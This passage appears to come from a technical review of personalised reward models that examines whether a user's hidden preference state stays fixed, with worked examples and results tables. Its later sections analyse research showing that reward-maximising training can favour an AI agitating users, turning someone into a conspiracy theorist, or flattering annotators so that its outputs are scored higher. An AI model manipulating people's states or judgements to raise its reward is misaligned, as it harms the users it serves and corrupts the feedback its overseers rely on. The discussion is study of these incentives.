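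VPL can be compared with two simpler methods. One trains a separate reward model for each person. The other, called a personalised reward model, trains a shared model together with a list of numbers for each known user. Unlike VPL, neither can handle a new user without further training. The table shows accuracy at the largest training sizes.

| Dataset | Users | One model for everyone | VPL | Separate models | Shared model with user numbers |
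|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 5 real | 64% | 64% | 62% | 68% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 simulated | 74% | 74% | 86% | 88% |
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 49% | 62% | 80% | 86% |

VPL beat the unpersonalised model only on P-SOUPS, whose creators gave the users opposing preferences, and even there it scored 18 points below separate models for each user. On TL;DR, a general-purpose reward model scored 65% without training on the annotators' answers, so training on thousands of those answers had added little.

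The results for individual Personal-LLM users suggest that VPL did badly because of posterior collapse. In the scores Dong and colleagues report, VPL matches the unpersonalised model to the percentage point for all eight users. User 8 agrees with the majority only 33% of the time. VPL and the unpersonalised model each correctly predicted 35% of that user's choices, while a separate model predicted 71%. Posterior collapse would produce this pattern, but Dong and colleagues did not examine z.

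### Is there a cost to safety?

Dong and colleagues warn of a "personalization tax", a loss of general ability when a reward model adapts to individuals. They took a reward model already good at recognising safe responses and correct reasoning, trained it further on each dataset, and tested it on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons with known answers. The table shows how often the model preferred the safer response.

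| Training data | Before | After, one model for everyone | After, separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 92% | 87% | 93% |
| Personal-LLM | 92% | 83% | 88% |
| P-SOUPS | 92% | 70% | 82% |

The separate models lost accuracy on the two simulated datasets, but the unpersonalised model lost more on all three. Reasoning scores showed the same pattern. On P-SOUPS, they fell from 84% to 77% for the separate models and to 58% for the unpersonalised one. These losses therefore seem to come from further training on these datasets, and personalisation may have reduced them.

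Dong and colleagues did not run this test on VPL. The main experiments in *SynthesizeMe!* measure only how well each method predicts preferences, although its researchers share Poddar and colleagues' concern about sycophancy. A reward model could keep its RewardBench score and still learn that a particular user likes flattery.

### A mixture that depends on the prompt

Instead of inferring z from a person's answers, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, train several reward functions at once and let the prompt determine how much each one counts. The predicted chance of preferring response A to response B is

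P(A preferred to B) = Σ w_k(prompt) × σ(r_k(A) − r_k(B))

where r_k is the kth reward function, w_k is its weight and σ is the logistic function. A request for a joke might give most weight to a function that has come to reward humour, and a medical question to one that rewards accuracy. Training needs only ordinary comparisons, with no record of who made them.

At this stage, everyone who writes the same prompt gets the same weights. A second stage therefore adds text about what the user wants. For each training comparison, it multiplies each function's weight by e^(−loss/τ), where τ controls how fast the weights change, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose two functions start with equal weights, and one gave the actual choice a probability of 80% while the other gave it 20%. With τ at 1, their weights become 0.8 and 0.2. The network that sets the weights then learns to reproduce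 these new weights from the text.

On HelpSteer2, the average accuracy was 78.3%, compared with 76.3% for a single reward function. On RPR, a dataset in which each comparison comes with a stated criterion such as clarity or humour, it was 82.2%, compared with 65.9%. When Shen and colleagues trained the models on a much larger general dataset and tested them on RPR, the advantage was only 1.1 points (81.1% compared with 80.0%).

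Each "user" in these results is a criterion rather than an individual person, and the added text specifies which criterion applies, so it is no longer hidden. Shen and colleagues describe their settings as partially synthetic and did not compare the method with VPL. The gains show that a model can switch between criteria when given the relevant one, but not that it could infer what someone wants from their past choices.

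### Learning from examples and response times

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* also infers preferences from past choices, but without a separate encoder. The model receives several of a person's comparisons as examples, followed by a new pair, and directly predicts which of the two the person will choose.

The researchers prove that a simplified version of this model can't adapt correctly to every new person from choices alone, even with unlimited examples. Suppose the responses differ in one feature, such as warmth, and θ is how much a person values it. The model estimates θ by averaging the person's choices, counting +1 for the warmer response and −1 for the other, and multiplying the average by a fixed number.

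| θ | Average choice | Average response time | Choice divided by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.231 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.190 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.120 | 8 |

The average choice levels off as the preference gets stronger, so no fixed multiplier can recover all three values of θ. People also answer faster when their preference is stronger, at least in the psychological model the researchers use. Dividing the average choice by the average time gives exactly 2θ, so multiplying by 1/2 recovers θ in every case.

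The researchers conclude that choices alone are insufficient, but their proof concerns a simplified model. Under the same assumptions, ordinary logistic regression could recover θ from enough of a person's choices. The correction also relies on averaging choices and response times across many people with the same preferences, because single response times are very noisy.

The researchers tested hidden-variable inference on real choices by 42 people, who each answered 60 to 200 questions about food. Participants chose between two pairs of foods and received one food at random from the pair they chose. The table shows accuracy for people held out of training, with GPT-2 as the model.

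| Examples | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Accuracy almost stopped rising after eight examples when the model used only choices, but it kept improving when the model also used response times. This is some of the better evidence that a model can adapt to real people it hasn't seen. But the researchers described each option using the participant's own earlier ratings of the foods, so the model already had information about what each person liked and only had to infer how they combined those ratings when choosing. A reward model for text has no such ratings, and people reading two long responses may take longer for reasons unrelated to how much they prefer one.

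### What a small gain can mean

A personalised model may barely improve on an ordinary one because people differ little, because they gave too few answers, or because their answers don't come from one stable source. The results on simulated users suggest that the method may also have failed to use information it had. The simulated Personal-LLM users differed, supplied plenty of data and never contradicted themselves, yet VPL did no better with information about who they were. A null result from VPL is therefore weak evidence about people unless the researchers also show that z was informative.

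Dong and colleagues argue that personalisation can add no more than the gap between an unpersonalised model's accuracy and a person's own consistency. The ten chatbot users in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 68% of their choices. By the conversion used for the kidney studies, that corresponds to making their usual choice 80% of the time, so even a perfect model of each person would be right no more often than that. The Bradley-Terry models on Chatbot Arena and PRISM scored between 62% and 71%. If those users were about as consistent, the models could have been more accurate, but some of that improvement could come from judging responses better, without personalisation.

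Having too few answers from each user is the easiest explanation to check. In *SynthesizeMe!*, a 70B language model acting as judge on Chatbot Arena became about 0.8 points more accurate with each extra answer from the user, between two and 15 answers. This suggests that the typical user's seven answers were too few. However, only users with many answers could contribute to the results at the upper end, and they may have been easier to predict. The judge might also have learned what people in general prefer from the extra answers. Giving it another user's answers would show how much of the gain came from learning about the individual user.

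This explanation can't account for the result on TL;DR, where each annotator gave thousands of answers and separate models still did slightly worse than a shared one. The personalised reward model's four-point lead hints at some lasting differences between the annotators, but Dong and colleagues give no margin of error for it.

**Small differences between people** are consistent with the disagreement on TL;DR, where at least one annotator disagreed with the others on 49% of pairs. People with identical preferences would disagree about that often if all five annotators judged every pair, 43% of pairs were toss-ups for everyone, and each annotator independently chose the summary they all preferred 97% of the time on the rest.

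| Measure | Five identical annotators | Dong and colleagues' figures |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with any disagreement | 48% | 49% |
| Pairs with at least 30% dissenting | 27% | 27% |
| How often each annotator matched the majority | 85% | 81–87% |

Five people with different but perfectly stable tastes could produce similar figures. Telling the two cases apart requires repeated judgements of the same pair, and Dong and colleagues list the consistency of the TL;DR annotators as unknown.

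**An unstable source** is the hardest of the three to identify. If an annotator's preferences shifted from week to week, a model trained on all of that person's answers would learn an average, and might do no better than one trained on everybody's. The PRISM results are also hard to interpret, because a mood that lasted through all five conversations would help a model predict a participant's remaining answers as well as a lasting trait would. The reported comparisons don't vary the time between the answers a model learns from and those it predicts. Researchers could vary it by giving the model a person's answers from one day, then testing it on that person's choices later that day and a week later.

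## What do these models assume about whether the hidden variable stays fixed?

Each of these models assumes that something different stays fixed between training and use. DPL lets z take a new value at every comparison but assumes that the distribution of values stays the same. VPL lets z differ between people but assumes that one value fits all of a person's answers and still applies when the model is in use. A prompt-weighted mixture such as MiCRo lets z change with the prompt, but not with the state of the person who wrote it.

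| Model | What z stands for | How often z may change | What must hold when the model is in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Nothing, because the model has no z | At every comparison | Pooled preferences match those in training |
| DPL | Anything hidden that affects a judgement | At every comparison | The mix of z values matches the mix in training |
| VPL | What one person's answers have in common | Never for the same person | The value inferred from earlier answers still applies |
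| Prompt-weighted mixture | Which reward function a comparison follows | At every comparison, with chances that depend on the prompt | The same prompt still calls for the same weights |

The ordinary reward model assumes that all the answers are noisy samples from one unchanging set of preferences, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call the "stable target" assumption. But Lambert notes that an annotator's preferences may shift over a long run of comparisons, while the model treats the answers as independent.

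### A fixed mix of states

Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that the distribution of the hidden variable z is fixed, so for any two responses there is a fixed probability that people will prefer the first. If everyone's mood changed every hour, the assumption would still hold as long as the share of people in each mood stayed the same.

A weekly pattern would break it. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention the day of the week as possible hidden context. Suppose that hurried people choose the shorter of two responses 90% of the time and relaxed people choose it 10% of the time. On weekdays 80% of people are hurried, and at weekends only 20% are. If developers collect comparisons only on weekdays, the shorter response wins

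0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

of them. At weekends it would win 26%, so a model trained on the weekday data would rank the two responses the wrong way round for weekend users. Collecting the same number of comparisons on each of the seven days would give 60%. That is correct for the week as a whole, but the model would still favour the shorter response at weekends.

### The same prompt on a different day

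Shen and colleagues treat each of MiCRo's reward functions as belonging to a subpopulation, but the first stage of training doesn't tie an annotator to one function, so the same annotator can follow different functions for different prompts.

The model can't represent a person who wants different things from the same prompt at different times. If someone asks how to fix a dripping tap while water is spreading across the floor, then asks again in the same words a month later out of curiosity, the model uses the same weights both times.

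*Latent Preference Coding* (2025) has a similar limit. One of its networks infers the weights of several hidden factors from people's recorded preferences, and another learns to predict those weights from the prompt. An annotator's state can affect the first network's estimates during training. But the model has no recorded preference to use when it answers a new prompt, so a user's state can affect the weights only if the prompt reveals it.

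MiCRo's second stage can partly account for changes in a user's state because it accepts text besides the prompt. Shen and colleagues suggest user instructions, demographic details or the history of earlier interactions. A history that included "short answer please, I'm about to board" would reveal much about the user's state. They also intend the network that sets the weights to keep adapting after deployment. However, the network learns one rule for turning text into weights and applies it to everyone, so a change that doesn't appear in the text has no effect on the weights. Shen and colleagues did not test whether the model could detect a change of state from a user's history.

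### Where VPL holds z constant

The assumption enters VPL through the first term of its training objective:

E_h E_z [log p(y | A, B, z)], with z drawn from q(z | other answers by h)

Here h is an annotator and y is that person's choice between responses A and B. The same z, which has no time subscript, has to explain both the answers the encoder receives and the answer the reward model predicts.

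Poddar and colleagues also write each answer as y = h(A, B), so it depends only on the annotator and the pair. If a real annotator judged the same pair differently on two days, the reward model could represent the difference only as chance. They say their work is less about inconsistency than about differences between people whose preferences may all be rational.

The objective doesn't specify how long z stays fixed. Poddar and colleagues suggest that z could represent, for example, an annotator's lived experience or the style of response the annotator would like. Lived experience changes over years, while the preferred style might change with the next request.

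What the encoder learns depends on which answers developers group together. In their language-model experiments, Poddar and colleagues used each training comparison four or eight times, each time with a different random sample of the same user's answers. If a person's answers came from ten sessions, most samples would mix several sessions. A mood from one session would seldom help to predict the next answer, so training would favour lasting traits. If all the answers came from one sitting, the person's mood would help every time, and the encoder would learn it as if it were a trait. This could easily happen if developers collected each person's answers in a batch.

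Other personalised reward models make the same assumption in different notation. Lee and colleagues divide each user's comparisons, regardless of date, into a reference set, from which the model infers the user's preferences, and a target set, to which it applies them. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes an earlier method, LoRe, that gives each user u a list of weights, w_u, showing how much the user cares about each of several qualities. Developers fit the weights using the sum of the log-probabilities of all the user's choices. The order of the choices doesn't affect this sum, so a choice from last year counts as much as one from this morning.

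For comparison, *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of long-term personalisation, writes a user's reward for response r to context x as R(x, r; u_t), where u_t lists the user's preferences at conversation t. If a preference has changed and the model still uses the old value, it ranks responses by an outdated reward.

VPL's control policies also assume that the hidden variable, z, stays fixed. For each recorded sequence of robot movements, Poddar and colleagues draw one z and use it to calculate the reward at every step. This suits a maze in which the user wants the robot to reach the same coloured spot throughout, but it would suit a conversation less well if the user who lost out on a job wanted consolation at first and practical advice ten minutes later. Developers could give the policy a new z halfway through, but it would have learned to act as though each value lasts until the end.

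### Does the encoder see the order of the answers?

In the language experiments, the encoder almost certainly does not use the order of the comparisons. Poddar and colleagues describe a self-attention layer that operates on the set of encoded comparisons, and they mention no positional encoding, which would mark each comparison's place in the sequence. Without one, rearranging the comparisons only rearranges the layer's outputs, and combining those outputs gives the same result.

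For the control tasks, they list a different encoder, a plain network with two hidden layers. Such a network could treat the first and last answers differently if it received them in separate input slots. But the simulated users' goals did not change, so an answer's position carried no information about what a user currently wanted.

Adding positional encoding to the language version would not be enough either. The training procedure draws each user's answers at random, so the last answer in a sample may not be the most recent. Developers would also have to record when people answered, keep the answers in that order and train the model to predict later answers from earlier ones.

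### Five hurried answers and one relaxed

Suppose a person is either hurried or relaxed and chooses the response that fits their state 90% of the time. Every comparison is between a short response and a detailed one. The person chooses the short response five times in a row and then the detailed one.

A fixed-type model assumes that the person is always hurried or always relaxed. A hurried person is nine times as likely as a relaxed one to choose the short response (0.9/0.1), so each short choice multiplies the odds of "hurried" by 9, and each detailed choice divides them by 9. Starting from even odds, the six answers give

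9⁵ / 9 = 9⁴ = 6,561 to 1

in favour of "hurried". The model therefore predicts a 90% chance that the next choice will be the short response. If the person became relaxed before the sixth answer and stays relaxed, the true chance is 10%.

Now suppose that a second model allows a 20% chance of switching between one answer and the next. It updates its estimate one answer at a time:

1. After five short choices, it gives a 97% chance that the person is hurried.
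2. Allowing for a possible switch lowers this to 0.97 × 0.8 + 0.03 × 0.2, or 78%.
3. The detailed choice lowers it to 28%.
4. Allowing for another possible switch raises it to 37%.

The predicted chance of another short choice is 0.37 × 0.9 + 0.63 × 0.1, or about 40%. This is well above 10% because the sixth answer could have been a slip by someone who is still hurried.

This model's prediction depends on the order of the answers. The table shows the prediction for different chances of switching, and what it would be if the detailed choice had come first instead of last.

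| Chance of switching between answers | Predicted short choice, detailed choice last | Predicted short choice, detailed choice first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (fixed type) | 90% | 90% |
| 1% | 82% | 89% |
| 5% | 61% | 86% |
| 20% | 40% | 73% |

The fixed-type model gives 90% in both cases, as would any model that only counts the answers.

Allowing for switches makes predictions less accurate when people don't switch. Even after a very long run of short choices, the model with a 20% switching chance never predicts more than a 73% chance of another short choice, although the true figure for a person who is always hurried is 90%. The table shows this trade-off as the average training penalty for the seventh answer.

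| What happened at the sixth answer | Fixed type | 20% chance of switching |
|---|---|---|
| The person had become relaxed | 2.08 | 0.55 |
| A hurried person slipped | 0.33 | 0.88 |

The switching model has the lower expected penalty if there is more than a 27% chance that the person is now relaxed. If people switch 1% of the time, that chance is 10% after these six answers, and the fixed-type model is better. If they switch 5% of the time, the chance is 36%, and the switching model is better even though the 20% switching rate it assumes is too high.

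More data usually improves an estimate, but a longer history makes the fixed-type model slower to recover. After the six answers above, the model would need four detailed choices in a row to return to even odds. If a person gave 100 answers while hurried, about 90 would be short choices and 10 detailed, leaving the odds at 9⁸⁰ to 1. If the person then relaxed, it would take about another 100 answers to bring the odds back to even.

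VPL is more flexible than a model with two types because its z can take many values, so it could represent someone who chooses the short response five times out of six. LoRe can represent this person with a single weight for brevity. If every pair differs by one unit of brevity, the weight that best fits the six answers is ln 5, or 1.61, which gives an 83% chance of another short choice. This is less overconfident than 90% but still far from 10%. If a person is hurried for half of the answers and relaxed for the other half, the best-fitting weight is zero, so the model would predict no preference about length even though the person has a strong one at every moment.

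### The label-flipping test

Poddar and colleagues say a key assumption is that the answers used to infer z represent the user accurately. To see how much errors matter, they reversed some of the answers that a trained VPL model's encoder received from each simulated user, then measured how accurately the model predicted rewards for that user.

With 25% of the answers reversed, VPL still did better than earlier methods. Accuracy was higher when the encoder received more answers, even when a larger share of them were wrong. With 50% reversed, VPL did no better than the Bradley-Terry model. Poddar and colleagues find this reassuring, since the answers then contain no information about the user and VPL does no worse than an ordinary model.

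Extra answers help as much as simple counting would predict. Suppose each answer identifies which of two users gave it unless it has been reversed, and ties are broken at random. With 25% of answers reversed, the majority points to the right user 75% of the time with two answers, 84% with four, and 93% with eight. With 50% reversed, it points to the right user 50% of the time, however many answers there are.

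The researchers designed the test to represent new users who resemble those in training but answer some questions differently. It also shows what happens when a person switches criteria and nobody records it. The two-user version of UltraFeedback contains only pairs on which the honesty user and the helpfulness user disagree, so reversing the honesty user's answer gives the helpfulness user's answer. If two of eight answers are reversed, the encoder receives the same information as it would from one person who judged six pairs by honesty and two by helpfulness. The match is less exact with four simulated users, because a reversed answer may agree with only some of the other three.

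On this reading, VPL can handle a person who gives out-of-character answers a quarter of the time, provided that their usual preferences have returned when the model makes its prediction. The test always measures predictions of the original user's preferences, so it doesn't cover a person whose preferences change for the last two answers and stay changed.

An encoder that ignores order would produce the same z for that person, but the correct predictions would be reversed. If the model were right 70% of the time for a person who had returned to judging by honesty, it would be right only 30% of the time for one who had permanently moved to helpfulness. The ordinary model, which has no personalisation, would score about 50% for either person, so VPL would do worse than it for the second.

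The result at 50% also looks less reassuring if people switch. Someone with a 20% chance of switching between hurried and relaxed after each choice will choose the short response about half the time over a long history. That total doesn't help predict the next choice. But the next choice will match the most recent one 69% of the time, so a model that knows the order of the choices can predict better than chance.

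### The case for a fixed value

A fixed z can be a reasonable approximation if the model uses it only briefly. If a user answers a few questions at the start of a conversation and the developers discard the resulting estimate at the end, z needs to stay the same only for minutes. An annotator state such as tiredness will often last that long. The 1% row in the table above then fits better than the 20% row, and assuming a fixed type does little harm.

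Some preferences also last much longer than a conversation. The kidney studies found differences between people that persisted across sessions. But those studies covered only two weeks, and a choice between transplant patients may depend less on mood than a choice between consolation and advice.

*PEARL* (2026), which presents a method for learning when some users' preferences drift, supports a weaker version of this defence. Its researchers don't test preferences that keep drifting at a constant rate, because they consider this unrealistic and expect preferences to settle after a period of change. In one of their simulations, 75% of users' preferences reverse over the first three of ten rounds of training and then stay fixed. The simulation assumes this settling, so it can't confirm that real preferences settle. Even if they do, a model that weights every answer equally will still rely on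 those from before the change. The argument also doesn't apply well to moods, which come and go.

The most practical defence is that VPL can easily infer z again. According to Poddar and colleagues, a new user usually has to answer only two to four selected questions, and developers could ask existing users the same questions at the start of each session. If three questions clearly separated hurried people from relaxed ones, and people answered in character 90% of the time, the majority of the answers would identify the current state 97% of the time. If people answered in character only 80% of the time, that would fall to 90%.

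This works only if developers set the old answers aside. Suppose the person in the example becomes relaxed and makes three detailed choices at the start of the next session. If the fixed-type model combines them with the previous six answers, the odds are still 9 to 1 in favour of "hurried", and it predicts an 82% chance of a short choice. If it uses only the three new answers, the odds are 729 to 1 in favour of "relaxed", and it predicts a 10% chance.

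Setting old answers aside also loses information about lasting traits. A user who has always wanted plain language would have to show this again in every session, using up questions that could have been about today's mood. Frequent questions would also be a nuisance, since a user who answered three per session, with two sessions a day, would answer more than 1,000 in six months. Developers could ask less often if they knew when a person's state had changed, but an encoder that ignores order can't distinguish a recent change from mistakes scattered through the history.

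## What changes when the hidden variable can move?

If a person's hidden state changes by itself, a reward model has to track it. A few researchers have built models for this, but they tested them on simulated changes. If the chatbot's own responses change the state, tracking is not enough, because a policy can raise its total score by moving people into states where responses score higher, whether or not those people would have wanted it.

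### Weights that drift

Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters Now*, study an agent with several objectives whose relative importance changes over time. Their method, Dynamic Preference Inference (DPI), treats the importance weights as a latent variable with a time subscript, ω_t. The weights are positive and add up to 1. At each step:

1. An encoder reads the last few states of the environment (three in the main experiments) and outputs a distribution over the current weights.
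2. The agent draws eight sets of weights from this distribution and keeps the set that gives the highest predicted total reward.
3. The policy, which receives these weights as an input, chooses an action.

The encoder's training objective has the same two terms as VPL's, one for fit and one for divergence from the prior. But DPI has no human choices to predict, so its fit term is the weighted sum of the agent's own returns:

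fit = β × Σ ω_k G_k

Here G_k is the agent's estimated return on objective k, meaning the reward it collects on that objective over time, and β sets how strongly the evidence counts.

Suppose the returns are 2 for progress and −1 for fairness. Equal weights give a weighted sum of 0.5, while weights of 90% and 10% give 1.7. With β at 1, the evidence favours the 90/10 weights by a factor of e^1.2, or about 3.3. The prior pulls the most probable weights back towards equal, to about 75/25.

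Cao and colleagues tested DPI in three simulated environments. In Queue, an agent waits for food and can cut in line, which is less fair. Sudden arrivals, slower service or a loss of energy make waiting riskier. In Maze, the agent has to reach the opposite corner while deadlines shorten, hazards appear or movement starts to use twice as much energy. The third environment has a running robot. The table gives the average total reward and the share of episodes in which the agent completed the task.

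| Agent | Queue, reward | Queue, success | Maze, reward | Maze, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | −4.2 | 10% | 16.2 | 1% |
| Weights set by a rule for each event | −3.5 | 25% | 10.4 | 0% |
| DPI | 10.3 | 40% | 30.2 | 59% |
| Tuned for reward alone | 15.0 | 1% | 85.6 | 0% |
| Tuned for success alone | −5.6 | 47% | −15.3 | 61% |
| Detailed rules with privileged information | 14.4 | 49% | 40.3 | 63% |

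DPI did much better than fixed weights, although the fixed-weight agent was a weak baseline in Queue, where an agent acting at random succeeded 17% of the time. Agents tuned for a single measure beat DPI on that measure and did badly on the other. The agent with detailed rules, which received signals about each event and adjusted its weights at every step, did better than DPI on both. On the running robot, DPI succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 53% for simple rules and nearly 100% for the detailed ones. So changing the weights helps, and DPI gets part of the benefit without receiving signals about what has changed.

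The weights describe the agent's own priorities, which it infers from what it is managing to achieve, with no human judgements involved. One of the additional training penalties pushes the weights towards objectives with high returns. Cao and colleagues say this discourages the agent from prioritising objectives it can't currently attain.

That could make sense for a robot, but it's a poor way to work out what a person wants. If a user who was turned down for a job wants consolation and the chatbot is bad at consoling, the returns on consolation will be low. DPI's logic would tend to lower the weight on consolation just when the user needs it. A reward model could keep DPI's time subscript and its reliance on recent history but would need to replace the returns with the person's choices.

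### Few tests on people

A limited search found few reward models with a time-stamped, session-level or sequential latent variable, and none had been tested on recorded changes in real people's preferences.

The simplest way to use time stamps is to give older comparisons less weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, write the reward as r(x,a,t), where x is the prompt, a is the response and t is the time of the comparison. They don't model how the reward changes. Instead, they fit the reward at the current time, T, and multiply each old comparison's training penalty by

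γ^(T − t − 1)

where γ is between 0 and 1. The most recent comparison has a weight of 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on. They apply this to DPO and call the result NS-DPO.

For the person who gave five hurried answers and then a relaxed one, a γ of 0.9 would lower the fitted chance of another short choice from 83% to 79%, and a γ of 0.5 would lower it to 49%. Faster forgetting also limits how much evidence the model can use. However long the history, the weights can't add up to more than 1/(1 − γ), which is equivalent to ten answers at 0.9 and two at 0.5. Discounting suits lasting changes in preference better than moods that come and go, because the model forgets what it learned about a mood and has to learn it again when the mood returns.

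Son and colleagues report that NS-DPO clearly outperforms methods that ignore time when preferences drift, and does as well as DPO when they don't. They created the drift themselves, for example by switching between the opinions of different groups or by relabelling comparisons with a second reward model partway through. The method fits one reward for everybody at a given time, so it could follow a change in public opinion but not a brief change in one user's mood.

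*HorizonBench* uses simulated users because the same conversation history can fit several different sequences of user states, so researchers can't tell from real conversations which response was right. The benchmark's generator starts with the states, creates a life event for each change and then writes the conversations. Each question has one correct option and four wrong ones, including one that would have been right before the change. If a model picks this outdated option in much more than a quarter of its errors, it is probably relying on an old preference.

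Some tests don't require knowing the true state, however. Researchers could give a model a person's earlier answers in their original order, then in a shuffled order, and compare how well it predicts that person's next choice. Researchers with suitable human data have studied other questions. Keswani and colleagues compared sessions of choices about kidney allocation but did not try to predict the next one. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, which includes real choices about food, gives each type of person a single fixed parameter.

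### When responses change the person

In Cao and colleagues' account of drift, the new weights depend on the old ones and on circumstances such as urgency or risk. The formula has no term for the agent's actions, so it can't represent the effect a chatbot's responses can have on the person reading them.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add the missing term. They start from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard description of a problem in reinforcement learning. An MDP specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and a reward for each step. Their dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP) adds a reward parameter, θ, which stands for the person's cognitive state and includes anything that affects their evaluations, such as beliefs and emotions.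 It does the job that z does in VPL. The world and the person then change together, with probability

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

where s is the state of the world, a is the AI's action, and s′ and θ′ are the values at the next step. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so a person in one state can evaluate what happens in another.

In their main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first, Bob gives a score of 10 to a turn without them and −100 to a turn with them. Seeing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he then gives 100 to turns with them and −100 to turns without. Over two turns, his scores total 20 if the system never shows him the theories and 0 if it shows them every turn. Over three turns, the totals are 30 and 100, so a system that maximises his total score will turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

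Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods already favour some people's states over others without saying so. Their mapping depends on simplifying assumptions, but it gives each method a recognisable incentive:

- Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning usually add up engagement, such as clicks, as it occurs. Each moment counts according to the person's state at that moment, so the system gains by creating states in which people click more.
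- Developers who fit a reward model once and then train against it over many turns use the person's state at the time of fitting. If a therapy chatbot learns its rewards from a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it will encourage those patterns and resist a later change of mind.
- In ordinary RLHF for language models, annotators judge a response after reading it. A response that flatters or misleads them receives the verdict of the person it has just influenced.

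They also prove a general result for a simplified case with two cognitive states, where one action moves the person permanently from the first to the second. If the average reward achievable after the move exceeds the best average without it, maximising the sum of moment-by-moment rewards will always favour the move over a long enough period.

These results show what the training objectives reward, but not how often real systems respond to the incentive. The examples are deliberately tiny, and Carroll and colleagues assume that the person's reward functions and how they change are already known. They leave tests with real human data to future work, but note that sycophantic chatbots and clickbait are consistent with the incentives they describe.

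### Ten turns with a calm user

Suppose a chatbot has ten turns with a user who arrives calm. The best response to a calm user scores 1 per turn, and the best response to an agitated user scores 2, perhaps because reassurance matters more to someone who is upset. The chatbot can agitate the user by spending one turn on an alarming response that scores 0, and can then keep the user agitated while giving the responses they like best. Leaving the user calm collects 10. Agitating the user first collects

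0 + 9 × 2 = 18

The advantage depends on how many turns the policy's training counts.

| Turns counted | Leave the user calm | Agitate the user first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 18 |

The policy doesn't need any concept of agitation to learn this, because training favours whichever sequence of responses has the higher total.

A better reward model would not remove the incentive. The policy gets 18 only if the reward model detects that the user has become agitated and scores responses accordingly. Under VPL, with z estimated once at the start, the reward model would keep scoring responses as if the user were calm, so the policy would gain nothing from the user's agitation. Re-estimating z at every turn keeps the estimate current, but if the developers also train the policy on the sum of the scores, the policy has an incentive to change z.

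Training on single responses removes the incentive for influence that is rewarded only later. Here, agitating the user scores 0 and the calm response scores 1. But it can encourage influence that is rewarded immediately and does harm later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that can show news or clickbait. Clickbait gets more reward at first but leaves people disillusioned, so they value later recommendations less. A system that counts only the next step chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead can learn to avoid it.

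### Are two points worth more than one?

The total of 18 beats 10 only if a point means the same in both states. Comparisons made within each state can't establish this.

Suppose each state has one alternative response, which scores 1 point less than the best one. A calm user's responses score 1 and 0, and an agitated user's score 2 and 1. Only score differences affect the Bradley-Terry model's predictions, so scores of 0.5 and −0.5 for the agitated user would fit the same comparisons equally well. With those scores, a policy that agitates the user would score only 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 in total, and the best policy would be to leave them calm.

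Agitating the user is worthwhile only if the best response to an agitated user has a value above 10/9 (about 1.11) on the calm user's scale. A reward model trained on the comparisons will still output a number for each state, but that number may depend on arbitrary details of training, and the policy will act on it regardless.

VPL converts scores to win probabilities, which puts the states on a common scale, but that scale is chosen by convention, not measured. In this example, the policy would then collect 6.2 by leaving the user calm and 5.9 by agitating them. If agitated users chose more consistently, with a difference of 3 points between their two responses, the policy would collect 6.9 by agitating them. It would then favour the states in which people choose most consistently, which may not be those in which they are best off.

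Developers could try to measure the missing quantity by asking people to compare a whole calm conversation with a whole agitated one, but the answer may depend on the person's state when they give it. Someone who is calm may say that the agitated conversation was worse, while someone who is still agitated may be grateful for all the reassurance. Carroll and colleagues point out that philosophers and economists dispute whether one person's evaluations at different times are comparable at all, and whether adding them up is the right way to assess a period of someone's life. A person in either state could also exaggerate to get their way.

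### Whose judgement counts?

Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant can either protect her considered plan or respect what she wants now. Knowing exactly what she wanted at both times doesn't settle which request it should follow.

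The choice makes a large difference in the ten-turn example. To compare the options, suppose the possible outcomes of a turn have the following scores in each state.

| Judged by | A turn with a calm user | A turn spent changing the user's mood | A turn with an agitated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The calm state | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| The agitated state | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose too that a calm user would stay calm without the chatbot, and that an agitated user would calm down after three turns unless the chatbot prolonged the agitation. The best policy then depends on which rule is used.

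| Whose judgement counts | User arrives calm | User arrives agitated |
|---|---|---|
| The user's state at each turn | Agitate them | Keep them agitated |
| Their state at the end | Agitate them | Keep them agitated |
| Their state at the start | Leave them calm | Keep them agitated |
| The state they would be in without the AI | Leave them calm | Let the agitation pass |
| A state chosen in advance, here the calm one | Leave them calm | Calm them at once |

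The argument for counting **each turn's own state** is that the person in that state is the one living through it. The objection is that this creates an incentive to agitate the user, as the first row shows. Someone who accepts the scores and agrees that they can be added could reply that agitating the user is best because it produces more satisfaction. Carroll and colleagues answer that this reply depends on the disputed assumptions about comparing and adding scores, and on the accuracy of the learned rewards.

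People often understand their interests better in hindsight, which is a reason to judge by their **state at the end**. But earlier objections don't count under this rule, so an AI system has even more freedom to manipulate people into approving of what it did.

Using the **state at the start** looks safer because the AI gains nothing from changing the standard it is judged by. But it can lock people into that state, as it does with the user who arrives agitated. It can also lead an AI to change people anyway. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this initial ambition will push him into poetry, even though he will hate the life once he has it.

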